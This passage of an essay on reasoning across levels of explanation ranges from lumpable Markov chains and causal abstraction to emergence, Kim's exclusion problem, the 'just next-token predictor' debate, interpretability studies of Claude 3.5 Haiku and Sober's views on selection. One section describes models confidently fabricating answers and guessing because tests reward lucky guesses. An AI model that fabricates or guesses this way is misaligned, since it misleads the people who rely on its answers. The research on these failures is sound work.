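An animal's past also starts to matter. Suppose that half the animals are wary and half are calm at first, and that each keeps its mood until it attacks. The wary animals attack sooner, so calm animals make up a growing share of those that have not yet attacked. The attack rate in that group falls from 0.30 on the first day to 0.24 on the second and 0.19 on the third, although no animal in that group has changed. An observer who knows only that an animal is peaceful could therefore predict its behaviour better by finding out how long it has been peaceful. Atay and colleagues call this a memory effect and expect it in most summaries of complicated populations.

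An unsafe merger can look safe. If a coin toss gave each peaceful animal a new mood every night, an evenly mixed population would stay even, and its attack rate would be 0.3 every day. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* calls such a chain "weakly lumpable", meaning that the merged system is also a Markov chain for at least one starting mixture. In a "strongly lumpable" chain, this holds for every starting mixture, with the same transition probabilities. The 0.3 rate therefore depends on the mixture, and a keeper who calmed all the wary animals would lower it to 0.1 without making any animal more "peaceful" in the coarse vocabulary.

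An inexact merger can still be good enough. If wary animals attacked with probability 0.12, the merged rate would always lie between 0.10 and 0.12, a difference few people would care about. Atay and colleagues suggest measuring the largest gap between the two routes, so that coarse descriptions can be ranked as more or less safe.

Their study of opinions shows that whether a coarse description is enough depends on who meets whom. Suppose 100 people each hold one of two opinions and copy the opinion of someone they meet. If every pair is equally likely to meet, the total number holding the first opinion is enough to work out the chances for the next step. Atay and colleagues then divide the population into two communities of 50 whose members meet mostly among themselves. A total of 50 could now mean 25 in each community, in which case about half of the meetings within a community are between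 people who disagree. It could also mean all 50 are in one community, in which case no meeting within a community changes anything. The total is therefore no longer enough, but a separate total for each community is. This gives 51 × 51 = 2,601 coarse states, compared with more than 10³⁰ fine ones. Similarly, knowing that half of a population is generous doesn't tell us how much help its members receive unless we also know whom the generous ones meet.

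The average state of a group's members also does not always predict how the group behaves. Suppose nerve cells fire when their voltage passes 6 on some scale, and half the cells are at 0 and half at 10. A cell at the average voltage of 5 would not fire, but half the cells do. According to Atay and colleagues, many models of brain tissue assume that a population responds as a single cell at the average voltage would. They say this is false in general when the response is not a straight line, though such models have had success with real brains.

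### Whether interventions agree

Two descriptions can match on everything observed so far and still differ on what would happen if someone changed something. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, therefore use interventions to define when a coarse description is faithful. A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine their values. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value, as when an experimenter holds a thermostat at 20 degrees regardless of the weather. One can intervene in the fine model and summarise the result, or make the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. The coarse model is a causal abstraction of the fine one if the results are the same for all the interventions under consideration.

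A coarse claim can be faithful for one set of interventions and useless for another. In one example, there are 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A coarse model can replace the individual votes with three group totals and still correctly predict the effect of running an advertisement. It can't predict what happens if someone makes voter number 3 vote yes, because that intervention doesn't correspond to any particular setting of the group's total.

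Beckers and Halpern tightened a 2017 definition by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, which required the probabilities in the two models to match. They object that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences. In their most extreme case, two unrelated models count as abstractions of each other because the comparison covers only one situation and no interventions. Their own definition requires the models to agree whatever the probabilities of the background conditions. "Peaceful animals attack at a rate of 0.3" fails this requirement because it holds only for an even mixture.

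Beckers and Halpern's other objection concerns which interventions count as equivalent. Suppose that in one machine, a first light controls a second. In another, the lights are unconnected, but the experimenter always sets both at once to the same value. If "set the first light" in the first machine can count as "set both lights" in the second, the machines appear to work the same way, although only the first has a connection between the lights. Beckers and Halpern prevent this by letting the correspondence between states determine which interventions correspond.

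Researchers use the same idea to test claims about what neural networks compute. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find intelligible algorithms inside AI models. Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it first adds the first two and stores the result in a certain group of units. To test this, researchers can run the network on 4, 5 and 6, record the activity of those units, and copy it into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the claim is right, a 9 replaces the stored 3, and the network should answer 12 instead of 6. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how to score such a claim by the proportion of these swaps, called interchange interventions, that have the same effect in the network as in the proposed algorithm. The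 score covers only the swaps that the researchers tried, so the network could still depart from the algorithm on other inputs.

### Checks for moving a claim between levels

Before carrying a claim from one level to another, someone can make four checks, in this order. An example to test is the argument "This wolf pack attacks its neighbours, so the wolves in it are aggressive."

1. **Name the property.** "Aggressive" could mean that a wolf attacks wolves from other packs, or that it readily attacks any wolf. The premise concerns attacks on other packs, and most readers will take the conclusion more broadly.
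2. **Name the relation between the levels.** A pack and its wolves are a whole and its parts. If the argument had been that a violent evolutionary history made wolves aggressive, the relation would be one of making, and it would need a causal mechanism.
3. **Ask whether structure matters.** It does, because a wolf that attacks strangers may live quietly with its own pack. How often it fights depends on whom it meets.
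4. **Test whether hidden differences change the answer.** "Member of the pack" merges breeding adults with yearlings. If only the adults attack, the rate for "a member" changes with the age of the pack, and removing one adult has a different effect from removing one yearling.

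## Explanations that say behaviour is nothing but something simpler

A lower-level explanation sometimes gives us reason to stop believing in the thing it explains, but not always. If a plumber traces a knocking blamed on a ghost to hot-water pipes that shrink as they cool, we no longer have a reason to believe in the ghost. If a doctor traces a fever to chemicals that white blood cells release, the patient still has a fever. People who call love "nothing but" hormones, or kindness "nothing but" a way for genes to spread, usually conclude that love or kindness isn't real, even though they have only explained it, as the doctor explained the fever.

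A lower-level account explains something away only if it contradicts what people believed about it. If children believe that a dead person is knocking, and the noise turns out to come from the pipes, they are wrong. A mother who loves her son believes that she wants him to do well, and the discovery that a hormone strengthens this wish doesn't make her belief false.

### Why the finest description can explain less

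The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an example in the 1970s. A rigid board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why, since the diagonal of the peg's face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too wide for the round hole. The same explanation covers pegs of steel or ivory. One could also try to calculate the path of every particle in the peg and the board, but the calculation would cover only this one peg and obscure the two facts that matter, its shape and its rigidity. Facts about particles do explain why the peg is rigid, but they give no reason to doubt that it is square.

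In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) made a similar case from physics. He accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including minds and bodies, but denied that this would let anyone reconstruct the world from those laws. Physicists had every basic law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, thirty years before they explained it. Anderson listed the sciences in order, from particle physics up to psychology and the social sciences. He wrote that "psychology is not applied biology" and argued that each science needs new concepts of its own.

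One of Anderson's examples resembles a failed inference from the traits of a process to those of its product. In an ammonia molecule, three hydrogen atoms form a triangle and a nitrogen atom sits to one side of it. The laws of physics are the same for both sides, and the nitrogen slips back and forth through the triangle about thirty billion times a second. In the heavier molecule hydrogen phosphide, the same flip happens at a tenth of that rate. Sugar molecules, with about forty atoms each, never flip, and all those made by living things spiral in the same direction. Symmetrical laws can therefore govern a lopsided object, and the lopsidedness appears as objects get larger.

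Psychological traits are harder to connect to their parts than shapes are. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Angry Atoms*, asks how atoms, which people picture as tiny billiard balls, could be angry. He answers by describing how a chess program works. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, scores the resulting positions, and works backwards to the best first move. So a machine can make plans even though none of its transistors does. This makes it less mysterious that alcohol can lead to angrier plans by affecting the part of a brain that ranks outcomes. Yudkowsky explains only angry behaviour, not how anger feels. He rejects the conclusions that anger is an illusion and that, being "mere hormones", it can never be justified. He is equally critical of people who think they have explained anger by saying it consists of atoms, because the explanation lies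 in the steps between the atoms and the anger.

Daniel Dennett called skipping those steps "greedy reductionism". In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he defended ordinary reductionism, which explains everything without miracles, and criticised people so eager to explain things that they leave out whole levels of theory. His example was the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to explain nearly all behaviour by reward and punishment. An explanation of kindness that goes straight from gene copying to the kind act is greedy in this sense because it leaves out the psychology that produced the act.

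### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers often discuss such cases as emergence, a term that covers two very different claims. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a system's large-scale state weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system's history step by step.

His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives if it has two or three. A five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, which is surprising because the rules don't include movement and no cell ever moves. But after watching one cycle, anyone can work out without a simulation that an undisturbed glider will be 100 cells further along in 400 steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws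 out debris and gliders in all directions. Nobody has found a way to tell whether it will grow forever except by running it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Its behaviour is weakly emergent if no shortcut exists, whether or not anyone knows that none does.

Strong emergence is the claim that some truths about a system do not follow, even in principle, from the truths about its parts. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, physics needs extra laws to connect brain states with experiences. Chalmers also uses "weak emergence" more loosely than Bedau, for anything unexpected given the rules, so he counts gliders as weakly emergent. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like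 magic" when it includes new causal powers that don't come from the parts. He adds that philosophers who claim scientific support for it keep citing the same few papers, which were about twenty-five years old when he wrote.

One can reject "nothing but" explanations without appealing to strong emergence, and sometimes without appealing to weak emergence either. Anyone can predict what Putnam's peg will do without a simulation, and the geometrical explanation is still the better one. Weak emergence does explain why someone can know a simple rule, such as "whatever reproduces better becomes more common", and still be able to predict little of what it will eventually produce. Only someone who argues about what a creature feels, rather than what it wants and does, has to accept or reject Chalmers's view.

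### Kim's objection that higher-level causes are redundant

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought that higher-level causes face a deeper problem than being hard to calculate. Suppose that Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. Her arm also moved because nerve cells fired and made the muscles contract, and if the firing was enough to move her arm, her wanting the peach seems to have had nothing left to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sets out the difficulty as four principles, each plausible alone, that seem unable to be true together:

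- Some events have mental causes.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- Mental causes are distinct from physical causes.
- No event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, except in cases like a house that catches fire from a dropped match and a lightning strike at the same moment.

Some philosophers give up the third principle and say that Jennie's desire is a state of her brain. On this view the desire is still a cause, but the same desire can presumably occur with somewhat different patterns of firing, and hunger for fish occurs in both people and sharks, whose brains differ greatly.

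The main reply rejects the fourth principle by treating the cause as whatever made the difference. If Jennie's nerve cells had fired in a slightly different pattern and she had still wanted a peach, she would still have eaten it, but she wouldn't have eaten it if she hadn't wanted one. So her eating depended on the desire and not on the exact pattern. Stephen Yablo illustrated the idea in 1992 with a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a scarlet card but would have pecked at a crimson one too, so the card's being red explains the peck better than its being scarlet. Christian List and Peter Menzies turned this into a direct argument against Kim in 2009.

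A strict version of the reply goes too far, since it implies that the card's being scarlet did not cause the peck at all. It is more sensible to count both its being scarlet and its being red as causes, and say that redness carries more information about when the pigeon will peck. A defender of Kim can answer that making a difference to an effect is not the same as physically producing it, and that only production counts as causation. Raatikainen (2018) replies that Kim's argument and its premises don't fit well with any systematic theory of causation.

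Whichever side is right, the objection does not support replacing motives with genes. A gene is made of atoms, which have sufficient physical causes and effects of their own. If lower-level causes make higher-level ones redundant, genes are as redundant as desires, and "she helped because her genes were selected for helping" fails along with "she helped because she cared".

### Survival machines and next-token predictors

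The claim that people are nothing but survival machines resembles the claim that language models are nothing but next-token predictors. Both describe the product of an optimisation process entirely in terms of what the process optimises for.

A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model takes in a text as a row of tokens, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the row and starts again. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives this as one of three ways to think about such models, and it correctly describes how they produce text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) finds some truth in "just next-token predictors" but lists the phrase as a misconception because it leaves out so much of what determines a system's performance. Researchers connected a model called Codex to online genetics databases, so that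 some of its tokens became search requests and the results came back as new text. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, even though all of them produced their answers one token at a time.

The blogger Scott Alexander compares the two claims directly in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He argues that "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of optimisation, because people and language models both come out of nested loops, with one optimisation process inside another:

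| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Outer loop** | Natural selection favours genes that help their carriers survive and reproduce | Companies design models to make a profit |
| **Inner loop** | The brain adjusts its connections to predict what the senses will deliver next | Training adjusts the weights to predict the next token |
| **What the loops produce** | Knowledge of the world, and methods such as carrying the one in addition | Probably also a model of the world, with methods for using it |
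| **What this runs on** | Odd patterns of activity in nerve cells | Odd patterns of activity in artificial units |

Alexander argues that a model trained to predict the next token need not contain anything that resembles a thought about the next token. In the same way, a person working out a sum isn't thinking about sex, although natural selection rewarded reproduction. She isn't thinking about predicting her sensations either, although she may have learned to add partly by predicting what her teacher would say after "three plus three is".

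Alexander admits that the most vivid form of the comparison is slightly inexact. "People are just survival-and-reproduction machines" describes people's outer loop, while "models are just next-token predictors" describes the models' inner loop. The matching claim about people would be that they are just predictors of sensations. He uses the mismatched version for teaching because many readers have never heard the theory that brains learn mainly by prediction. That theory is influential, but neuroscientists still dispute how much of the brain's learning it explains.

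The mismatch doesn't rescue the "nothing but" claim, because the criterion doesn't completely describe the product at either loop. It does matter for judging how strongly a criterion shapes its product. Natural selection can change a person's thoughts only through genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, whereas every step of training directly changes the weights a model computes with. So people's ability to think about things other than reproduction is weak evidence that a model's computations are equally far from prediction. Alexander also concedes too much when he writes that all human faculties can be explained by their effects on survival and reproduction. Calculus is too recent for natural selection to have favoured a talent for it, and that talent is better explained as a by-product of other abilities.

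Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) give two other arguments in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, one of them about function. If saying what a language model is really doing always required the lowest-level description, it wouldn't even be a next-token predictor, only a machine for multiplying numbers. People stop at "next-token predictor" because training optimised the model for that task. But developers then train it further to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it becomes a question answerer. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to improve it as a toy. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reformulated it for that use.

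This argument works against people who define a thing by what its makers optimised it for. It doesn't settle what happens inside a model, because by that definition a model that had finished only its first stage of training would be a mere predictor, even if it already had all the mechanisms it later uses to give advice.

Their other argument, which does concern what the model has learned, compares the "just next token" claim with the gene's-eye view of evolution. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. An explanation has to describe the larger patterns each model has learned. The philosopher David Hull made a similar distinction in biology between replicators, the units that get copied, and interactors, the units that interact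 with their environment and succeed or fail as wholes. On this view, a biologist who follows only the copying misses how genes work together in an organism. The parallel is loose. Sentences consist of tokens roughly as genomes consist of genes, but training adjusts weights, not tokens. Grzankowski and colleagues also treat the gene's-eye view as largely discredited, though many biologists still use it, and a biologist can follow genes without denying that organisms have other properties.

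In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner describe the general mistake most clearly. They call it the "redescription fallacy", which is to argue that a system can't have an ability because its workings can also be described in humbler terms. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, yet it produces harmony. The argument would be sound only with evidence that nothing fitting the humbler description could have the ability. But exposing the fallacy doesn't prove that a model has any particular ability. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up answers its makers had stored in advance, and most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent. A model could in principle be somewhat like that, and finding out requires examining its internal workings.

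### How one model decides where a line ends

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it predicted line breaks. Many documents have a fixed line width, and a line break is a token, so this task is literally next-token prediction. It is harder than it looks because the model receives only a list of numbers that stand for tokens, not the page's layout. In one test text, the lines were at most 50 characters wide and the current line had reached 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needed ten characters with its space and full stop, so the right prediction was a line break. In an otherwise identical text, the next word was "tin", which fitted.

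The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to keep a running count of characters in the line, and it measures the width of earlier lines. It compares the two to estimate how much room is left. Another part of the network has already predicted a likely next word. If that word is longer than the remaining space, a line break becomes more likely.

The model stores each count from 1 to 150 as a point on a twisting curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions of the network's activity. On a straight line, 150 counts would be too close together to tell apart, and giving each count its own dimension would use more dimensions than needed. To compare the count with the line width, some components of the network rotate one curve against another so that the two match best just before the line is full. Several components do this with different offsets, and together they give a more precise estimate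 than any one could. Gurnee and colleagues compare the units that respond to particular ranges of the count to "place cells" in mouse brains, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

They also erased the six dimensions, which made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next but changed them little elsewhere. When they replaced the stored count with the pattern for a different count, the model's decision to break the line changed to match. These interventions are much better evidence than a correlation, because they identify a quantity that the model uses.

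The model predicts the next token by counting, measuring and comparing. Someone who knew only the training criterion could have foreseen that it would get good at line breaks, but not how. The study covers one model and one narrow skill, and counting characters is much simpler than understanding a novel. But it shows that predicting tokens doesn't have to mean recalling which token most often follows the last one.

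### Does a criterion that ignores truth produce a model that ignores truth?

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that ChatGPT produces "bullshit". They meant this in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, of speech without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't bother. The argument runs roughly as follows:

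1. Designers built and trained the model to produce likely, human-sounding text, not true text.
2. So the model either has no intentions at all, or intends to sound human rather than to convey truths.
3. Either way it is indifferent to whether its statements are true.
4. Text that comes from such indifference is bullshit.

If the model has no intentions, it is indifferent to truth only in the way a rock is. Hicks and his colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions. That is a good reason to be careful with the sentences, but it doesn't show that a model without attitudes has a careless one. If the model does have intentions, the argument is a carry-over inference from what training rewards to what the model aims at, and it needs evidence about the model.

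The first premise is also only partly true of the chatbots people use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes a stage of training after word prediction in which people rank a model's answers for honesty as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. This stage rewards truth, but imperfectly, because raters can reward only what seems true to them. Word prediction itself also gives some reward for tracking facts, since true sentences are somewhat more likely continuations than false ones. Hicks and his colleagues grant this but reply that a human bullshitter can also be right fairly often without caring about the truth.

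That reply is fair, so a high rate of true answers can't settle the matter. A thermostat is indifferent to wallpaper in the sense that its behaviour doesn't depend on it, so a better test is whether what the model writes depends on anything inside it that tracks truth. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for something like this using simple statements, such as that a certain city is in a certain country. In the larger models they studied, the activity for true statements separated from that for false ones along a consistent direction, and a detector trained on one topic often worked on others. When they shifted the activity along this direction, a model that was labelling statements as true or false began to label false ones true and true ones false.

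Other researchers have found such detectors fragile. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that two earlier kinds failed when the statements contained "not", which suggests that they were detecting something other than truth. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced the problem to a second direction that depends on whether a statement is negated, and built a detector that accounts for it. All this work concerns short factual sentences. A model could also represent the truth but write something else.

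In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied a case closer to ordinary conversation, again in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of units that promote declining to answer and are active by default when someone asks a question. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppresses them. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, they stayed active and the model replied that it didn't know. When the researchers switched on the units that signal a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess. At least some fabricated answers therefore seem to come from a false signal of familiarity, and a system whose output depends on such a signal isn't wholly indifferent to whether it knows the answer. Familiarity is a crude guide, though, since one can recognise a name and know nothing else about the person.

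The way answers are scored may explain much of the remaining carelessness. Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". If a right answer still earned a point but a wrong one lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and "I don't know" would score better.

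## What a history of selection tells us about an individual

Someone who knows that a test rewards lucky guesses can predict that the models which did best on it will tend to guess. Reasoning from the conditions in which something did well to the qualities it has now is the strongest kind of carry-over inference. Dawkins gave an example at the start of *The Selfish Gene*. If a man has had a long and prosperous life among Chicago gangsters, we can guess that he is tough, shoots quickly and attracts loyal friends. Our genes have also survived in a highly competitive world, so we can expect certain qualities in them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

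1. Whatever has prospered for a long time in demanding conditions probably has qualities that help things of its kind to prosper there.
2. Our genes have prospered for a long time in highly competitive conditions.
3. So our genes probably have qualities that help genes to prosper in such conditions.

The conclusion is about genes, but Midgley read the passage as telling people that they are essentially gangsters. Dawkins answered that he meant genes, and that a man who had risen to the top of the Church of England would have served equally well as an example. A gene's qualities, in this argument, are its effects, which can include killing or care. Wilson describes how red fire ant workers with one variant of a gene behead queens that have no copy of it, probably recognising them by smell. A gene that makes mothers feed their young can survive competition with other genes just as well.

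The argument can also be applied to people. Every living person's ancestors all had children, so people probably have qualities that helped their ancestors to have children. This version is sound, but we can't infer anything about ruthlessness from it without knowing what those ancestors' lives were like, since even the gangster needed loyal friends.

The inference is stronger the more times selection has been repeated. Suppose that one newcomer in ten to the Chicago underworld is a quick shooter, and that half of the quick shooters survive for twenty years but only a tenth of the other men do. Out of 1,000 newcomers, 50 quick shooters and 90 others survive, so a survivor has a 36% chance of being a quick shooter, which is well above 10% but still less than half. Now suppose that sons take after their fathers and face the same dangers. The odds that a survivor is a quick shooter grow by a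 factor of five in each generation, and after three generations 93% of the survivors are quick shooters. We can therefore infer more about a gene from its survival over millions of years than about a gangster from one long life.

### Why a warbler flies south

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire began its migration on the night of 25 August. One part of the answer, the proximate explanation, is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and a cold front with northerly winds set it off that night. The other part, the evolutionary explanation, is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so in earlier generations the birds that responded to such cues by leaving had more descendants than those that stayed.

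A warbler migrates while there are still plenty of insects. Migration evolved because of winter hunger, but the bird isn't hungry when it leaves and may have no idea that winter is coming. Anyone who inferred from the evolutionary explanation that the bird was fleeing starvation would be wrong about what goes on inside it.

In 1963 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four questions: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it arose over the history of the species. The first two are proximate and the last two evolutionary. For the warbler, the question about development is whether a young bird has to learn when and where to fly, and the question about history is whether its ancestors lived in the tropics all year, as some of its relatives still do.

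Mayr told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, that a full explanation of anything in biology needs both kinds of cause. He gave the bird's "genetic programme" as the evolutionary cause of its migration, which blurs his own distinction between the two. The programme operates in the bird on the night it leaves, so it is part of the mechanism. The evolutionary cause is the reason birds with that programme did better than birds without it.

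Kevin Laland and colleagues questioned the distinction in *Cause and effect in biology revisited* (2011). They argued that causes run in both directions, since what animals do changes the selection that acts on them. A peahen's preference for splendid tails is part of how she chooses a mate, and it is also why such tails evolved. The biologist Andy Gardner replied in 2013 that evolutionary explanations answer a separate question, about what a trait is for, however complicated the history. The reply is convincing in the peahen's case. Her preference appears in both explanations, but how she chooses and why males have such tails are still different questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other.

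### Traits that selection favours and traits that come along

Evolutionary explanations can also misidentify the trait that brought success. Elliott Sober illustrated this in 1984 with a child's toy, which *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes in detail. The toy is a closed container of balls with several shelves, each with narrower holes than the one above. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. In Sober's terms, there is selection *for* small size, because size made the balls fall, and selection *of* green balls, because they are the ones that fell. Similarly, hearts evolved because they pump blood, and their thumping noise is a by-product.

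The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if two traits always occur together, nothing in the theory of natural selection determines which of them selection favoured. Sober replied that every experiment biologists do to find out would then be pointless, which he thought absurd enough to refute Fodor's premises. The experiment is easy with the toy that sorts balls by size. If some of the small balls are painted red, they still fall, which shows that the toy selects for size and not colour.

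A cruel trait can therefore spread even if the cruelty itself never helped the animals reproduce. Suppose that male birds that fight off rivals leave more offspring, and that the hormone behind the fighting also makes them rough with their own chicks. If the gain from fighting outweighs the loss of a few chicks, both traits will spread, and someone who looked for an advantage in the roughness would not find one.

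Luque thinks the toy is misleading in another way, because a filter always holds something back, whereas selection only requires one type to multiply faster than another, as with the microbes in the dish.

### The children in the reading class

Sober's other well-known example is a class that admits only children who can read at third-grade level, roughly that of an eight-year-old. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why Sam can, since he could read before he applied. In Luque's retelling, Sam learned with his father's help, a teacher taught Aaron to spell, and Marisa enjoyed reading *Where the Wild Things Are* by herself. Sober concluded that natural selection can explain how common a trait is in a population but not why a particular individual has it, a position philosophers call the Negative View.

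*Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen, 2019) defends the view with an example from dating. Rose always chooses blue-eyed partners, which explains why all her partners have blue eyes. But her current partner, Thom, had blue eyes before she met him and would have had them whatever she preferred.

The philosopher Karen Neander objected that natural selection does more than admit or reject what is already there. It is cumulative, meaning that it preserves one improvement so that later variation can build on it. Her illustration was a lottery ticket with seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. One can redraw all seven numbers until they all match at once, or keep each correct number and redraw only the rest. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, who sides with Neander, derives formulas for the average number of draws:

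all seven at once: 30⁷ ≈ 22 billion

keeping matches, in a fixed order: 7 × 30 − 6 = 204

keeping matches, in any order: (ln 7 + 0.58) × 30 ≈ 76

Arthur points out that the stack of ever finer sieves in Sober's toy gives the same result as the last sieve alone, because nothing new appears on the way down. In evolution, by contrast, selection made the early stages of the eye common, so later mutations could improve on them. Without selection, animals with good eyes would almost certainly never have existed. Neander inferred from this that selection helps to explain why any particular hawk can see well.

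Sober agreed that cumulative selection builds complex traits but denied that her conclusion follows. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, reconstructs his reasoning. Selection for dark moths explains why a particular moth is dark rather than pale only if that same moth would have been pale had selection favoured pale ones. But it would not have been pale, because its dark parents would either have died without offspring, so that it never existed, or have survived and still had a dark moth. The argument assumes that no individual could have had different parents, which some of Sober's critics dispute.

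Birch accepts that assumption for the sake of argument and attacks the test. Suppose that leaves on the line and a drivers' strike both prevent a traveller from getting from London to Paris. He would still be stuck if either one were removed, so by Sober's test neither explains why he is in London and not in Paris. Birch concludes that the test is too strict and argues that selection can pass a better one. Witteveen replies that asking "why is this moth dark and not pale?" takes the moth's existence for granted. The moth's parents' genes determine its colour, even though selection may determine whether it exists.

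In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng (2025) thinks that the two sides have mostly been answering different questions. Selection is part of the explanation of why this dark moth exists, but usually not of why the moth, given that it exists, is dark and not pale. Cheng considers both questions legitimate but thinks that the Negative View, as a claim about all cases, is false even for the second. Bacteria can pick up genes from other bacteria during their lives. If a bacterium acquires a gene that selection had made common in another species, the same bacterium would have existed without the gene under different selection. Cheng finds further exceptions where an animal's traits depend on which microbes live in it, and where genes compete within one animal's body.

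The bacterium is a good counterexample to the Negative View because it was already alive when it got the gene. In an earlier case, selection shapes the surroundings an animal grows up in, and Witteveen answered that this is a developmental explanation that happens to involve selection. The same answer would defend the Negative View here, but only if development includes everything that affects an individual after it comes into existence. Sober's point still holds for most inherited traits of most animals.

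This doesn't weaken the gangster argument, though, which is about evidence. If we learn that Sam is in the class, we can be confident that he reads, and if we learn that Thom is Rose's partner, we can infer that he probably has blue eyes, although neither fact explains the trait. Similarly, a history of selection can be good evidence of what an individual does even if it doesn't explain why that individual does it.

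### Different minds with the same score

The admission test shows that Sam can read, but not how. He may sound words out while Marisa recognises them at a glance. If the school uses the same passage every year, another child may have learned it by heart from an older sister. All three would get full marks, and the difference would appear only when they were given a new book.

Selection leaves the mechanism undetermined in the same way. Suppose an animal faces ten kinds of situation and can either act or hold back in each. It could follow any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. If its ancestors met only six of these situations, and only one response worked in each, selection would remove all but 2⁴ = 16 rules. Those 16 work equally well in the six ancestral situations and differ only in the other four. Selection can still affect the mechanism, since a big brain uses energy and a slow decision can be fatal,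 and some of the 16 rules will take less energy or time to follow than others. But which ones do depends on how the animal is built, and can't be worked out from the selection criterion alone.

Dawkins describes a kind of cooperation that requires very little mind. Some fifty species of small fish and shrimp live by picking parasites off larger fish, and many swim into the larger fish's mouth to do it. The large fish could swallow its cleaner afterwards but usually doesn't. A person in its position might reason that a good cleaner is worth more than one meal, or might feel grateful, but the fish doesn't need to do either, or even to remember past favours. Each cleaner keeps to its own territory and the large fish keep returning to the same spot, so those that spare their cleaners can use them again. The fish does whatever worked for its ancestors, without making the calculation that Dawkins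 attributes to the biologist. Its restraint is real, but we shouldn't infer from it that the fish is shrewd or kind.

### Organisms that carry out what used to work

In 1992, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, drew the general conclusion that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of earlier generations. An animal executes its adaptations by doing what they make it do, whether or not this still raises fitness. A fitness-maximizer would instead check whether its behaviour was producing descendants, and change it if not.

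A change in conditions can reveal the difference between what selection favoured and what an individual wants. In the early 1980s, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz watched male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were large, brown, shiny and dimpled like the females. The males clung to the glass in full sun, and ants attacked one of them. For millions of years, approaching large, brown, dimpled things had led to offspring. A beetle that wanted offspring would have given up on the bottle, but these males were attracted only to a certain look.

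An adaptation can therefore outlive its usefulness. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) give the example of the human appendix. They regard it as an adaptation for digesting cellulose that people no longer need, though some biologists now think it helps the immune system. Human desires can also fail to match what would now increase fitness. Sperm banks in the United States pay their donors, whereas men who pursued fitness would be willing to pay the bank.

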